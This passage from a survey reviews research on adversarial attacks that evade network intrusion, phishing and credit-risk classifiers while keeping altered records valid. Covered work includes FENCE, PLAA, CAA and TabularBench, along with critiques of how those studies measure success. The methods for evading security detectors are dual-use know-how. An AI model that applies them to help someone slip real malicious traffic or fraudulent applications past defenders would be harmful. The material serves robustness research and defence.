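The 2021 study learns constraints with a more general method that does not require an expert to pick out primary features. It is based on an algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described in 1984. The program starts with every rule it can express, goes through the genuine records one by one, and deletes each rule that a record breaks. The remaining rules form the rule set.

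Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two binary features and two records. The first feature could be "the protocol is TCP" and the second "a TCP flag is set". Both are false in the first record and true in the second. Four rules are possible, each forbidding one combination of values.

| Possible rule | What it forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, or a flag | Neither TCP nor a flag | Deleted because of the first record |
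| TCP, or no flag | A flag without TCP | Kept |
| Not TCP, or a flag | TCP without a flag | Kept |
| Not TCP, or no flag | TCP with a flag | Deleted because of the second record |

Together, the two remaining rules require a TCP flag in all TCP traffic and in no other traffic. In real networks, only TCP traffic has TCP flags. The rule that all TCP traffic has one might only reflect the small sample, and a single TCP record without the flag would delete it. False rules therefore remain when there are too few records, and one faulty record is enough to delete a true rule.

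For categorical features, the rules list sets of permitted values. For continuous features, the researchers used a clustering program to divide the observed values into ranges, then treated each range as a category.

When features have more than two values, one must also decide how strict the rules should be. A rule set is sound if every record it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid record. Suppose the first feature can be A, B, C or D and the second can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16 combinations. The data contain only four of them: A4, B4, C4 and D1. The rules the program learns depend on how many values of each feature a rule may list.

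| Values listed per feature | Combinations accepted | Combinations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |

If a rule may list one value per feature, only one rule remains: "the first feature is D or the second is 4". It accepts the four observed combinations and the unseen combinations D2, D3 and D4. If rules list three values per feature, the program memorises the data. Those rules can't accept an invalid record, provided the data are clean. An attacker could get only exact copies of known records accepted, but the rules would also reject most new genuine traffic.

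Sheatsley and colleagues chose one value per feature for their experiments, the setting that gives the attacker the most freedom. This is a fair choice for a study meant to show that rules protect a model, since stricter rules would have made the protection look better.

The number of possible rules multiplies with every feature, so the researchers cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. Checking the remaining 10,000 or so possible rules against the data took 180 seconds, not counting the clustering, which took days. Each additional binary feature doubles the work, so checking the rules for all 41 features would have taken about 6,000 years, even if the 30 discarded features had all been binary.

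The program kept 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD. Some match what experts know about networks, such as the rule that a refused connection carries zero bytes. The 2020 study lacked rules of this kind. Others describe attackers' habits. In one, connections that failed during the opening exchange with a particular service were spread across many destinations, a pattern the researchers traced almost entirely to probing attacks. An attacker could break that rule without violating any protocol.

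The second dataset came from *Phishing Dataset for Machine Learning* (Tan, 2018), which describes 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones by 48 features, such as the length of the address and the share of links that lead to other sites. The 2021 study used ten of these features and derived 1,995 rules from them.

### Repairing examples that break the rules

The researchers attacked both models with PGD and then tried to repair every example that broke a rule. They adapted the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland algorithm (DPLL) for the repairs, a standard method for finding values that satisfy a set of logical rules. DPLL tries a value, works out what follows from it, and goes back to try another if it reaches a contradiction.

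A UDP record with a TCP flag breaks the rule that a record must either use TCP or have no flag. If the program keeps the protocol fixed, it can make the record valid only by removing the flag. If it must keep both the protocol and the flag fixed, it cannot repair the record.

In the experiments, the program could change at most 20% of the features, which means two out of ten or eleven. It chose the features whose current values satisfied the fewest rules. The 20% limit keeps the repaired example close to the one that fooled the model, but it can also make a repair fail when a valid example exists somewhat further away.

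PGD tends to change all the features at once, which leaves a lot to repair. The researchers therefore designed a second attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). Like the JSMA, it computes for each feature i

Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ and bᵢ have opposite signs, and Sᵢ = 0 otherwise.

It then moves only the feature with the largest |Sᵢ|, by a small step in the direction of Sᵢ's sign, and recomputes. The small steps come from PGD. After the last step, DPLL repairs the example if necessary.

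They also required each altered feature to stay within the range of values found in genuine records of the original record's class. For example, if denial-of-service traffic always has a rescaled packet rate between 0.75 and 1, an altered denial-of-service record must stay in that range. These limits at least roughly address the problem of an altered record losing the characteristics of the attack. But they apply to one feature at a time, and a class such as denial of service includes several different attacks, so a record could still combine values that never occur together in any one of them.

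After more than ten steps, at least 60% of PGD's examples broke the rules on both datasets, and the highest rate was 82%. On the phishing data, DPLL could not repair about 40% of the PGD examples. After ten steps, at most 10% of CSP's examples broke the rules, and DPLL repaired nearly all of those. The headline result is that enforcing the rules restored 34% of the phishing model's accuracy under PGD (apparently 34 percentage points).

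The researchers also checked whether the rules rejected genuine data. Rules learned only from the training records rejected 1.7% of the NSL-KDD test records and 0.45% of the phishing test records. These rates are far below those for PGD examples, so the rules capture some real properties of the data. But both rates are still high for a filter that discards anything invalid. On a network with a million connections a day, a 1.7% rate would mean 17,000 false alarms.

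### Why the conclusions differ

In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues criticised the earlier study for relying on experts to identify the constraints, but did not discuss its opposite conclusion. The two experiments differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD features | All 41 | 11, without protocol or service |
| Rules | Which features can occur with each protocol | Which combinations of the 11 features can occur |
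| Limits for each class | None | Values must stay in the range for the original class |
| Attacks | Adaptive JSMA, with repairs during the search | PGD and CSP, with repairs afterwards |
| Size of repair | Protocol switch plus all incompatible features | About two features |
| What counts as success | A malicious record classified as benign | Any misclassification |
| Comparison | Network data against images | The same examples before and after repair |

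Every rule in the 2020 NSL-KDD experiment depends on the protocol, which is not among the 2021 study's 11 features, so the two studies share no NSL-KDD rules. The smaller set also lacks the service and the count of file operations, the two features that the 2020 attack changed in nearly every example on one network, so the 2021 attacker would have lacked the easiest targets under any rules.

The class-specific ranges would probably also have blocked some of the changes the earlier attack made most often. For example, if no denial-of-service record in the data used IRC, the later study would not let the attacker change such a record to use it.

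The 2021 study counts an example that DPLL cannot repair as correctly classified, on the grounds that an input that cannot exist poses no threat. About 40% of the phishing examples from PGD fell into this group. If that share applies to the run with the 34-point gain, the scoring rule alone could account for the whole gain. The researchers also saw the model correctly classify many repaired examples, so the rules did have some effect, but the paper does not separate that effect from the effect of the scoring rule.

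On NSL-KDD, when PGD ran for many steps, more of its examples became impossible to repair, and this scoring raised the model's measured accuracy. Running an attack for longer can't make a model safer, since a real attacker would keep the valid example from an earlier step or change different features. A fairer measure would count a record as safe only if no step of any available attack produced a valid example that fooled the model.

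The choice of attack seems to me the most important difference, because the 2021 study's second attack, CSP, mostly produces examples that already obey the rules. DPLL leaves such examples unchanged. After ten steps, at least 90% of the CSP examples obeyed the rules, so enforcing them could change the verdict on at most 10% and raise accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The reported gain against PGD was 34 points.

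The two findings are compatible if we distinguish between two kinds of attacker. An attacker who ignores the rules produces many invalid records, and a test that counts those as successes exaggerates the danger. An attacker who changes few features and takes the rules into account is hindered much less by them. The 2021 experiment is better evidence for a claim about PGD than for the general claim that constrained domains are more robust. The 2020 experiment shows that one set of rules failed to protect some fragile models, but not whether a fuller set would do better.

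There is some evidence that differences between the two attacks might help explain the opposite conclusions. Early trials for the 2021 study enforced the learned rules after every step instead of at the end. In some cases, the valid records formed "archipelagos", small islands that the attack could not leave. The 2020 attack also enforced its rules during the search but did not have this problem, perhaps because it could switch protocols and clear all the incompatible features in a single move. Running both attacks on the same feature set with the same rules would help show whether the attacks themselves account for the different results.

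### Old records and unconstrained tests

Both studies rely on old data. The KDD Cup 1999 records come from a network that researchers simulated in 1998 for DARPA, the US military research agency. According to *KDD Cup 1999*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, attack traffic in the original simulation could often be identified by a single packet field unrelated to the attack. In 2009, Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues found a huge number of redundant records in the KDD version, so they created NSL-KDD. Fraunhofer FKIE explains that they also increased the share of records that many classifiers got wrong. Error rates on NSL-KDD therefore do not translate directly into error rates on a network.

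The University of New Brunswick, which published NSL-KDD, cautions that it may not represent real networks well. Al Tobi and Duncan found inconsistencies in the KDD records. Such errors can loosen learned rules and give the attacker freedom that a real network would not allow. In the 2020 method, one faulty record can make a feature count as compatible with the wrong protocol, and in the 2021 method it can delete a true rule.

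The two studies use the same old data, so its age can't explain why they disagree, but it does limit what they show about current detectors. For instance, the link between IRC and benign traffic comes from one simulated network. The 2020 attack did equally well on the newer UNSW-NB15, however, which suggests that its success was not specific to NSL-KDD. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) describes the scarcity of data as a long-standing obstacle in this field, which may be why researchers kept using such an old collection.

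Researchers still test security classifiers without domain constraints. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) ran five attacks on phishing and intrusion detectors, including models trained on UNSW-NB15 and on the same phishing collection as the 2021 study. Each attack could change every feature independently by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For UNSW-NB15, they replaced each protocol, service and connection state with a number. If TCP were 6 and UDP were 7, an attack could produce a value of 6.4, which matches no protocol.

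They consider unconstrained changes more reasonable for phishing, because the attacker builds the page. But they say each of the 48 phishing features has only two or three possible values. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its two values are at least two standard deviations apart. As with one-hot categories, any change within a budget of 0.3 therefore produces an invalid value.

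Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that their attacks may produce records that no real traffic could generate, and leave constraints to future work. They call their robustness scores upper bounds on the difficulty a realistic attacker would face, but lower bounds would make more sense, since extra restrictions can only make an attacker's task harder. Even a lower bound requires a strong attack, and their results vary widely with the attack. One phishing detector, a set of decision trees, averaged 98.0% accuracy against an attack that estimates gradients, which are mostly zero for such models, but 36.2% against an attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

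## Packets and traffic flows: what the attacker's own machine controls

The NSL-KDD experiments altered records, and nobody turned the altered records back into traffic. Newer datasets describe flows, which makes it easier to study how packets produce the records. A flow is the series of packets that two machines exchange over one connection. A program such as CICFlowMeter reads the packets and computes about 80 statistics for each flow, including packet counts, sizes, rates and the time between packets. The attacker can choose many of the packets, and can change the statistics only through them.

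### How five extra packets change a flow

Suppose an attacker's machine sends ten 500-byte packets over two seconds. The attacker then adds five 100-byte packets between the first and the last. The table counts only the packets the attacker sends.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 15 |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Duration | 2 s | 2 s |
| Mean packet size | 500 bytes | 367 bytes |
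| Smallest packet | 500 bytes | 100 bytes |
| Largest packet | 500 bytes | 500 bytes |
| Standard deviation of size | 0 | 189 bytes |
| Packets per second | 5 | 7.5 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| Mean gap between packets | 0.22 s | 0.14 s |

The extra packets change eight of the ten values. If the original packets carry the attack, the attacker can't leave them out. Adding packets can never lower the packet count, the total bytes, the duration or the largest size. Adding them within the same two seconds also raises both rates. To lower the rates, the attacker has to make the flow last longer. Spreading the same 15 packets over four seconds gives 1,375 bytes per second.

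An attacker who adds 100-byte packets needs 17 of them to bring the mean size below 250 bytes. Adding them raises the packet rate from 5 to 13.5 per second, so the attacker may gain nothing if the detector also treats a high packet rate as suspicious.

A full flow record also describes the packets that come back. When someone attacks a server, those packets come from the server, and the attacker can influence them only indirectly. When an infected computer contacts its operator's server, the attacker controls both ends. Whether an attacker can directly change a given feature therefore depends on the attack.

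### FENCE: changing a family of features together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, designed an attack that keeps such records consistent while it searches. They call a feature vector feasible if some raw data would produce it. They group dependent features into families whose members must change together, and choose one representative for each family, such as the number of packets sent. The attack then works as follows:

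1. It computes the gradient for every feature that the attacker can change and selects the feature with the largest one.
2. If that feature is independent of the others, the attack moves it in the direction that makes the record look more benign. If the record is now too far from the original, projection brings it back within the budget, an L2 distance.
3. If the feature belongs to a family, the attack moves the family's representative and recomputes the other members.
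4. If the new record is too far from the original, the attack halves the step and tries again.
5. It repeats this until the model classifies the record as benign or a limit on the number of steps is reached. It then translates a successful vector back into raw data, if the features came from raw data.

The recomputation follows simple formulas. A mean must equal a total divided by a count and lie between the minimum and the maximum. If the attack raises the total bytes, it divides the new total by the count to get the new mean. Shares of a whole must add up to 1. Bytes per packet must stay within a certain range, because the researchers cap packets at 1,500 bytes. Recomputing keeps the record consistent with the dependencies that someone has written down, but the record may still violate others.

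A botnet is a group of infected computers under one operator's control. Chernikova and Oprea used recordings of a botnet called Neris from a Czech university network, training a model on two recordings and testing it on a third. The model's 756 features summarised each minute of connections by port. The attacker could change the 432 features that describe sent traffic, but only by adding connections. This left the infected computer's existing traffic unchanged, so its attack should have kept working.

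Before the FENCE attack, the detector caught 397 of the 407 malicious test examples. At an L2 distance of 16, FENCE succeeded in 99% of cases. The chance that the detector scored a random malicious example above a random benign one fell from 0.98 to 0.93 at distance 8 and 0.12 at distance 12. Beyond distance 10, no attack needed more than 12 new connections.

In one example, the attack added 12 connections on port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. The printed log entry for one connection lists 87 packets, 112,404 bytes and a duration of 432 seconds. If all 12 were like this, they would add about 1.3 megabytes of traffic, which an attacker could easily send.

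Two details make the example less convincing. The connection lasts over seven minutes, although the features cover one-minute windows, and the other machine sends nothing back, although TCP normally requires a reply before any data flows. The original botnet logs contain a similar one-sided connection, so such an entry is possible, but the experiment produced only log entries and no actual traffic.

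The second model detected malicious domains among those that a large company's computers had contacted. It used 89 features, and the attacker could change 31 of them. The researchers had only the features, not the underlying traffic. They tested the attack on 412 malicious domains that the model had classified correctly.

| Attack | Success at distance 20 | Keeps the dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3% | Yes |
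| FENCE, choosing features at random | 91.7% | Yes |
| FENCE, with random features and step sizes | 57% | Yes |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack from image research | 98% | No |
| The same image attack, repaired afterwards | 0.5% (2 of 412) | Yes |

The paper misprints the last rate as 0.005%. One unrepaired record shows a single computer making 233.56 connections to a domain, but an average of 59.94 per computer. Correcting the average moves the record well away from the version that fooled the model. Here, keeping the record consistent during the search mattered far more than choosing the best feature, since even choosing features at random succeeded in over 90% of cases.

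Some feasible changes are still impractical. One successful example raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years or obtain an older domain. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and note that the attack can keep the feature fixed.

### What power a real attacker has

FENCE's main tests assume that the attacker can see inside the detector. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) examines how a real attacker would get such access. Its attacker already controls at least one machine inside the network and wants to stay unnoticed. The paper distinguishes five kinds of attacker power.

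| Power over | How the attacker could get it | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Break into a well-protected machine, or into the vendor's network | Unlikely |
| Features | Guess from knowledge of common network statistics | Partial knowledge is likely, full knowledge is not |
| The trained model | Break into the detector and read its code | Very unlikely |
| Feedback | See which connections the network blocks, read the alarm console, or buy the same product | Limited at best |
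| The input | Send different traffic, or tamper with feature extraction | Changing traffic is realistic, changing vectors is not |

Attackers struggle to get feedback from the detector. Alarms go to the network's administrators, so an attacker often can't tell whether an attempt has raised one. Each attempt also sends more suspicious traffic, which other defences may detect. An attacker who had taken over the detector, and so had access to the trained model, would have more direct ways to cause harm than adversarial examples. The most realistic attacker therefore changes real traffic, knows some of the features and gets no feedback from the detector.

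Few studies have tested this attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues list 39 attack scenarios from papers published up to March 2021, and only five involve changes to traffic. They classify FENCE as a feature-space attack, though it checks its constraints. FENCE also includes a test of a transfer attack by someone who knows the features but not the model or its training data. When the training data had equal numbers of malicious and benign domains, 40% of the examples made for a neural network also fooled a logistic regression model. The share rose to 98.2% when there were 50 benign domains for each malicious one. Real security data usually contain far more benign cases than malicious ones, so the higher figure may be closer to practice.

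Apruzzese and colleagues describe two of the traffic-level attacks in detail. Aiken and Scott-Hayward altered packet contents, knowing only some of the features and getting no feedback, and detection fell from 99.9% to 70%. Wu and others trained a program to add redundant data to botnet packets, which evaded the detector almost 80% of the time after a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues consider the second attack less feasible because it needs feedback, but they think a few dozen queries would probably not prompt a manual investigation.

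A test against a stronger attacker can still be useful to a defender. A detector that resists an attacker who can see everything should also resist one who has to guess, provided both can change the same features. Which features the attacker can change is therefore as important as what the attacker knows.

### Forty-two features under the sender's control

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) states which features the attacker can change. The study uses CIC-IDS2017, five days of recorded traffic that includes floods, port scans and password guessing. Earlier researchers had found errors in how the original dataset's flows were built and labelled, so Zaro used a corrected release. Removing exact duplicates and a few flows with conflicting labels left about 1.7 million flows, each with 82 features.

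Zaro's rule is that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software structures the exchange. The rule treats 42 features as mutable, including the number, size and timing of sent packets, the flow's duration, its active and idle periods, and its overall rates. It treats the other 40 as fixed. Most of these describe the victim's replies, and the rest include TCP flags, the protocol and the initial window sizes, which limit how much data a machine will accept at first.

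The list follows the rule only roughly. As Zaro acknowledges, some of the 42 features, such as bytes per second, also depend on the victim's replies. The list also treats the ratio of received to sent packets as fixed, although the attacker can change it by sending more packets. FENCE only adds traffic, but Zaro's attacker may also lower features such as the packet count. A flood with half as many packets might no longer overwhelm its target, and the study did not test this.

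**Budgets in real units.** The budget ε separately limits how far each feature can move after it is log-transformed and rescaled. In the original units, a step of ε multiplies or divides 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. At ε = 0.2, the median factor across the 42 features is 1.9, which would let a total of 5,000 bytes rise to about 9,500 or fall to about 2,600. At ε = 0.5, the median factor is 5. Zaro treats this larger budget as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

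This handles different scales much better than a fixed step on the raw values would. A factor of two is a similar change for bytes and for seconds, though it may take the attacker very different amounts of effort.

Zaro tested two models built from many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks. Each detector's threshold allowed about 1% false alarms on benign traffic. The attacks ranged from projected gradient descent (PGD) to searches that change one feature at a time and keep any change that lowers the detector's score. The table shows the share of attack flows that each detector caught. The last column covers unaltered attacks of a kind missing from the training data.

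| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Strongest attack, ε up to 0.2 | Strongest attack, ε = 0.5 | Unfamiliar kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

A weak search could make the tree models look more robust than they are, so Zaro also ran an exact search, which either finds a successful change within the limits or proves that none exists. At ε = 0.2, it proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows were safe with either tree model. This is much stronger evidence than a failed attack, though it applies only to these 42 features and these limits.

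Zaro suggests that the tree models may rely on replies and flags, which this attacker cannot change, but does not test this. If they do, the models' robustness depends heavily on whether the list of fixed features is correct.

Zaro checked eight formulas that every genuine flow obeys, such as "bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration". On average, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke a given formula, depending on the attack and budget. Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recomputing the features these formulas define after every step. At budgets up to 0.2, worst-case detection by the convolutional network rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, while the transformer's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%. The tree models stayed at 99.8% under the attacks in this comparison.

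Making the flows consistent hardly weakened the attacks, whereas repairing the image attack in the FENCE study made it fail almost every time. The timing of the repairs probably explains much of the difference. Zaro's attacks were repaired while they were running, so the next step could adjust for each repair, but the image attack was repaired only after it had finished.

**Unfamiliar attacks.** Some researchers use altered versions of known attacks to estimate how well a detector will handle new ones. Zaro tested this by leaving one kind of attack out of the training data at a time. XGBoost caught 99.7% of altered flows at realistic budgets, but only 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing flows when those kinds were left out of training. Averages over all six kinds hide large differences, since every model caught all the distributed floods, probably because they resemble the ordinary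 floods that remained in the training data.

The results also varied with the random sample used for training. The transformer caught 88% of unfamiliar botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The test sets for botnets and web attacks were small, with 221 and 32 flows per run, so Zaro draws no conclusions about either. On a second dataset, detection rates were again lower for unfamiliar attacks than for altered ones, by 16 to 68 percentage points. An attacker with several methods may therefore do better by switching to an unfamiliar one than by disguising a familiar one.

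### Changing statistics or changing packets

Three other recent attacks handle the link between packets and statistics differently. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a single change to add to every malicious record. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a flow one packet at a time.

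| | Universal change | NetDiffuser | PLAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack alters | Packets and bytes in both directions, and duration | 16 to 30 flow features, depending on the dataset | Each packet's size, timing and flags |
| What it recomputes by formula | Eight rates, averages and ratios | Nothing | All the flow statistics |
| What it preserves | The other 63 features | A statistical resemblance to real flows | The original contents and flags, to which it can only add |
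| What counts as success | The detector classifies an attack as benign | The detector loses accuracy even after a filter has removed suspected adversarial examples | An attack that the detector used to catch passes as benign |
| Reported success | About 90% at the larger budgets | 8% to 50% | 87% to 97% |

The success rates are not comparable because they measure different things. None of the three studies sent or replayed the altered traffic on a network.

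**The universal change.** Zhang and colleagues give explicit formulas for the eight dependent features, so their constraints are easy to check, but they are incomplete. The attack can raise the packet count without changing the gaps between packets, although five extra packets shortened the mean gap in the earlier example. It also lets the attacker choose the number and size of returning packets, which Zaro's rule forbids. That assumption might hold for an attacker who controls both ends of the connection, but not for one attacking someone else's server.

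Zhang and colleagues report that the constraints reduced the success of a standard gradient attack by more than 50%, while Zaro found that repairs made little difference. But Zhang and colleagues also cut the number of freely changeable features from 76 to five, which may well explain most of the reduction. Zaro compared attacks on the same 42 features with and without repairs.

In NetDiffuser, Kumar and colleagues automatically select features that correlate only weakly with others. This requires no expert, but correlation does not show who controls a feature. One of their examples is the size of the smallest returning packet, which the other machine determines. Weakly correlated features can also depend on each other. As the researchers note, changing the size of the smallest packet can affect the mean packet size.

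NetDiffuser adds noise to a real record, then removes it step by step while pushing the selected features towards a misclassification. Removing the noise affects the whole record, so the other features can change too. The result may resemble real traffic but no longer describe the original attack.

One detector for the UNSW-NB15 dataset had 89.1% accuracy before any attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reduced this to 16.4%, and NetDiffuser reduced it to 65.7%. After the filter, accuracy was 62.2% under FGSM and 46.8% under NetDiffuser. NetDiffuser therefore did more damage than FGSM only when the filter was in place, and the filter lowered accuracy further under NetDiffuser. NetDiffuser's measure of success also counts benign flows that the detector wrongly flags, which do not help an attacker hide.

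Building a flow from packets avoids many of these problems. If a program computes every statistic from the same packets, the mean must match the total and the count. PLAA keeps each packet's original contents and adds padding. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program gets a reward when the detector scores the flow as more benign, and a penalty when the traffic rate moves away from the original or the padding grows.

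You et al. say that their attacker does not know the detector's features. But at every step, their program takes as input the same flow statistics that the detector uses. It also learns from the detector's scores over thousands of training rounds. By the standards of Apruzzese et al., this requires unusually good access, such as a private copy of the same product.

Consistent packets can still fail as an attack. PLAA changed the traffic rate of slow denial-of-service attacks by an average of 33% to 63%, depending on the detector. These attacks keep a web server busy with requests that never finish, so they rely on sending little data. PLAA changed the rate of password guessing by 40% to 76%. Slower guessing could still succeed eventually, but padding might make a server reject the login messages. The researchers evaluated PLAA on datasets and left tests with real malicious traffic to future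 work.

PLAA evaded random forests in 88% to 93% of cases, while Zaro's random forest detected over 99% of altered flows. The studies used different versions of CIC-IDS2017, and their detectors and alarm thresholds also differed. The size of the changes probably doesn't explain the gap, since PLAA's average changes to slow denial-of-service flows were smaller than the doubling that Zaro allows.

Another possible explanation is that PLAA can add TCP flags, which Zaro treats as outside the attacker's control. An attacker's machine does set the flags on the packets it sends, and special software can set them freely. But some flags are used to close the connection, so adding them at random could end the attack. Repeating PLAA with the flags fixed would show how much of its success depends on them. Sending the altered packets to a test server would show whether the attacks still work.

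## Loan and card-fraud records: keeping mixed features valid

An attacker who alters network traffic changes packets, and a program recomputes the statistics from them. A loan application has no raw data like packets. The applicant fills in some fields, a credit bureau supplies others and the lender calculates the rest. The model's input is a single row of amounts, counts and categories. Card-fraud detectors use similar rows.

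### One loan record

Researchers often test credit models on records from Lending Club, an American company that arranged personal loans online. These models predict from a loan application whether the borrower will repay. The attacker is an applicant whom the model would classify as likely to default. The record below is invented, but its features are typical.

| Feature | Value | Type | Who determines it |
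|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | Continuous | Applicant |
| Term | 36 months | Categorical (36 or 60) | Applicant |
| Purpose | Debt consolidation | Categorical | Applicant |
| Yearly income | $48,000 | Continuous | Applicant reports it |
| Interest rate | 1% a month | Continuous | Lender |
| Open credit accounts | 8 | Integer | Credit bureau |
| Credit accounts in total | 15 | Integer | Credit bureau |
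| Monthly instalment | $332.14 | Derived | A formula |

The instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly rate r and the number of months T:

I = L · r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

Here (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.43077, so the instalment is 143.077 / 0.43077, or about $332.14. If the applicant asks for $9,000, the instalment must fall to $298.93. A record that combines a $9,000 loan with a $332.14 instalment is invalid, and the lender's software could reject it before it reached the model.

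Other rules are simpler. Nobody can have more open accounts than total accounts, and every loan has exactly one term. The interest rate is harder to handle because, although the applicant doesn't set it, the lender might offer a different rate on a smaller loan, and the formula does not capture that.

### Putting the rules into the attack

Running an ordinary attack and then repairing the altered records failed in two tests reported in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021). In the first, projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled a neural network on 22.2% of 4,000 Lending Club records, but every altered record broke a validity rule. The researchers then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record close to each altered one. The solver found one for 2.4% of the records, and none of those still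 fooled the model. In the second test, on botnet traffic, the solver repaired every altered record, but none of the repaired records fooled the model.

Their first alternative turns each rule into a penalty, a number that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from it. For an equation, the penalty is the difference between the two sides. For "a must not exceed b", it is the excess of a over b. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,000 but leaves the instalment at $332.14, the penalty is 33.21. If it also raises the open accounts to 17 out of 15, that adds 2. (In practice the features are rescaled first.) The attack then maximises

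model's loss − sum of the penalties

A penalty only discourages invalid records, and this version of PGD produced valid successes for just 9.85% of the loan records. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that it took steps of the wrong size and got stuck among invalid records. Their replacement, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), works as follows:

1. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
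2. It takes a gradient step on the loss minus the penalties, partly continuing in the direction of the previous step.
3. It moves the record back within the budget if necessary.
4. It overwrites every feature that a formula determines, such as the instalment.
5. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

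The fourth step repairs only equations. Rules such as "open accounts must not exceed total accounts" still depend on the penalty.

MOEVA, the other attack from the 2021 study, searches without gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, which is valid, then repeatedly combines and randomly alters them. It ranks the candidates by the model's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty, putting first those that no other candidate beats on all three. Since MOEVA needs only the model's scores, it also works on decision trees. Simonetto and colleagues report that it produced valid, successful attacks for 97.5% of the loan records against the neural network and 41.5% against a random forest.

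The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs the faster attack, CAPGD, first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. The table shows the share of defaulting loans that five neural networks still classified correctly. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as failed.

| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
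| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The older penalty attack had no effect on any of these five networks. CAPGD did much better than MOEVA against VIME, and MOEVA did much better against TabTransformer, so it makes sense to run both. Running both, as CAA does, also saves time. Against RLN, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA alone took 50.

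On botnet traffic, CAPGD failed completely against all five networks, while MOEVA cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. RLN was still 94.0% accurate after MOEVA's usual 100 rounds of search, but Simonetto and colleagues found that 1,000 rounds also cut its accuracy to zero. A high score against one of these attacks may therefore only mean that the attack stopped too early.

He and colleagues avoid explicit rules. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses records into short codes and expands the codes back into records, and they alter the code instead of the record. They count an adversarial example as successful only if it is statistically indistinguishable from genuine data. This approach should help where nobody has written the rules down, but a record can look typical and still have an instalment that is wrong by a few dollars.

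### TabularBench

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to build a public benchmark for tabular data, a counterpart to RobustBench. It covers loans, botnet traffic, malware, phishing addresses and the survival of intensive-care patients. For each, they trained the same five kinds of network with and without adversarial training, and with and without extra synthetic data, producing more than 200 models in total. In the loan data, they treated the 19 features under Lending Club's control as immutable.

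Accuracy before an attack was a poor guide to robustness. The five loan models initially differ in accuracy by about three percentage points, but under CAA their accuracy ranges from 0% to 53.6%. Among models with standard training, robustness to attacks that ignore the domain constraints also showed no relation to robustness to attacks that obey them.

Adversarial training had very uneven effects on the loan models. It raised TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. STG, the most robust network before adversarial training, fell from 53.6% to 12.1%. TabNet no longer detected any defaulting loans, even without an attack. Synthetic data often helped, but no method of generating it was consistently best. The simplest method, which combines half the features of one record with half of another from the same class,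 gave the best result most often, in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network.

CAA assumes an attacker who can see inside the model and knows every rule. Simonetto and colleagues point out that a lender may also compute secret features from the application, so an applicant who lowers the loan amount would change values they don't know exist. TabularBench leaves out gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which banks and payment firms commonly use.

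### FraudBench: one attack under four sets of rules

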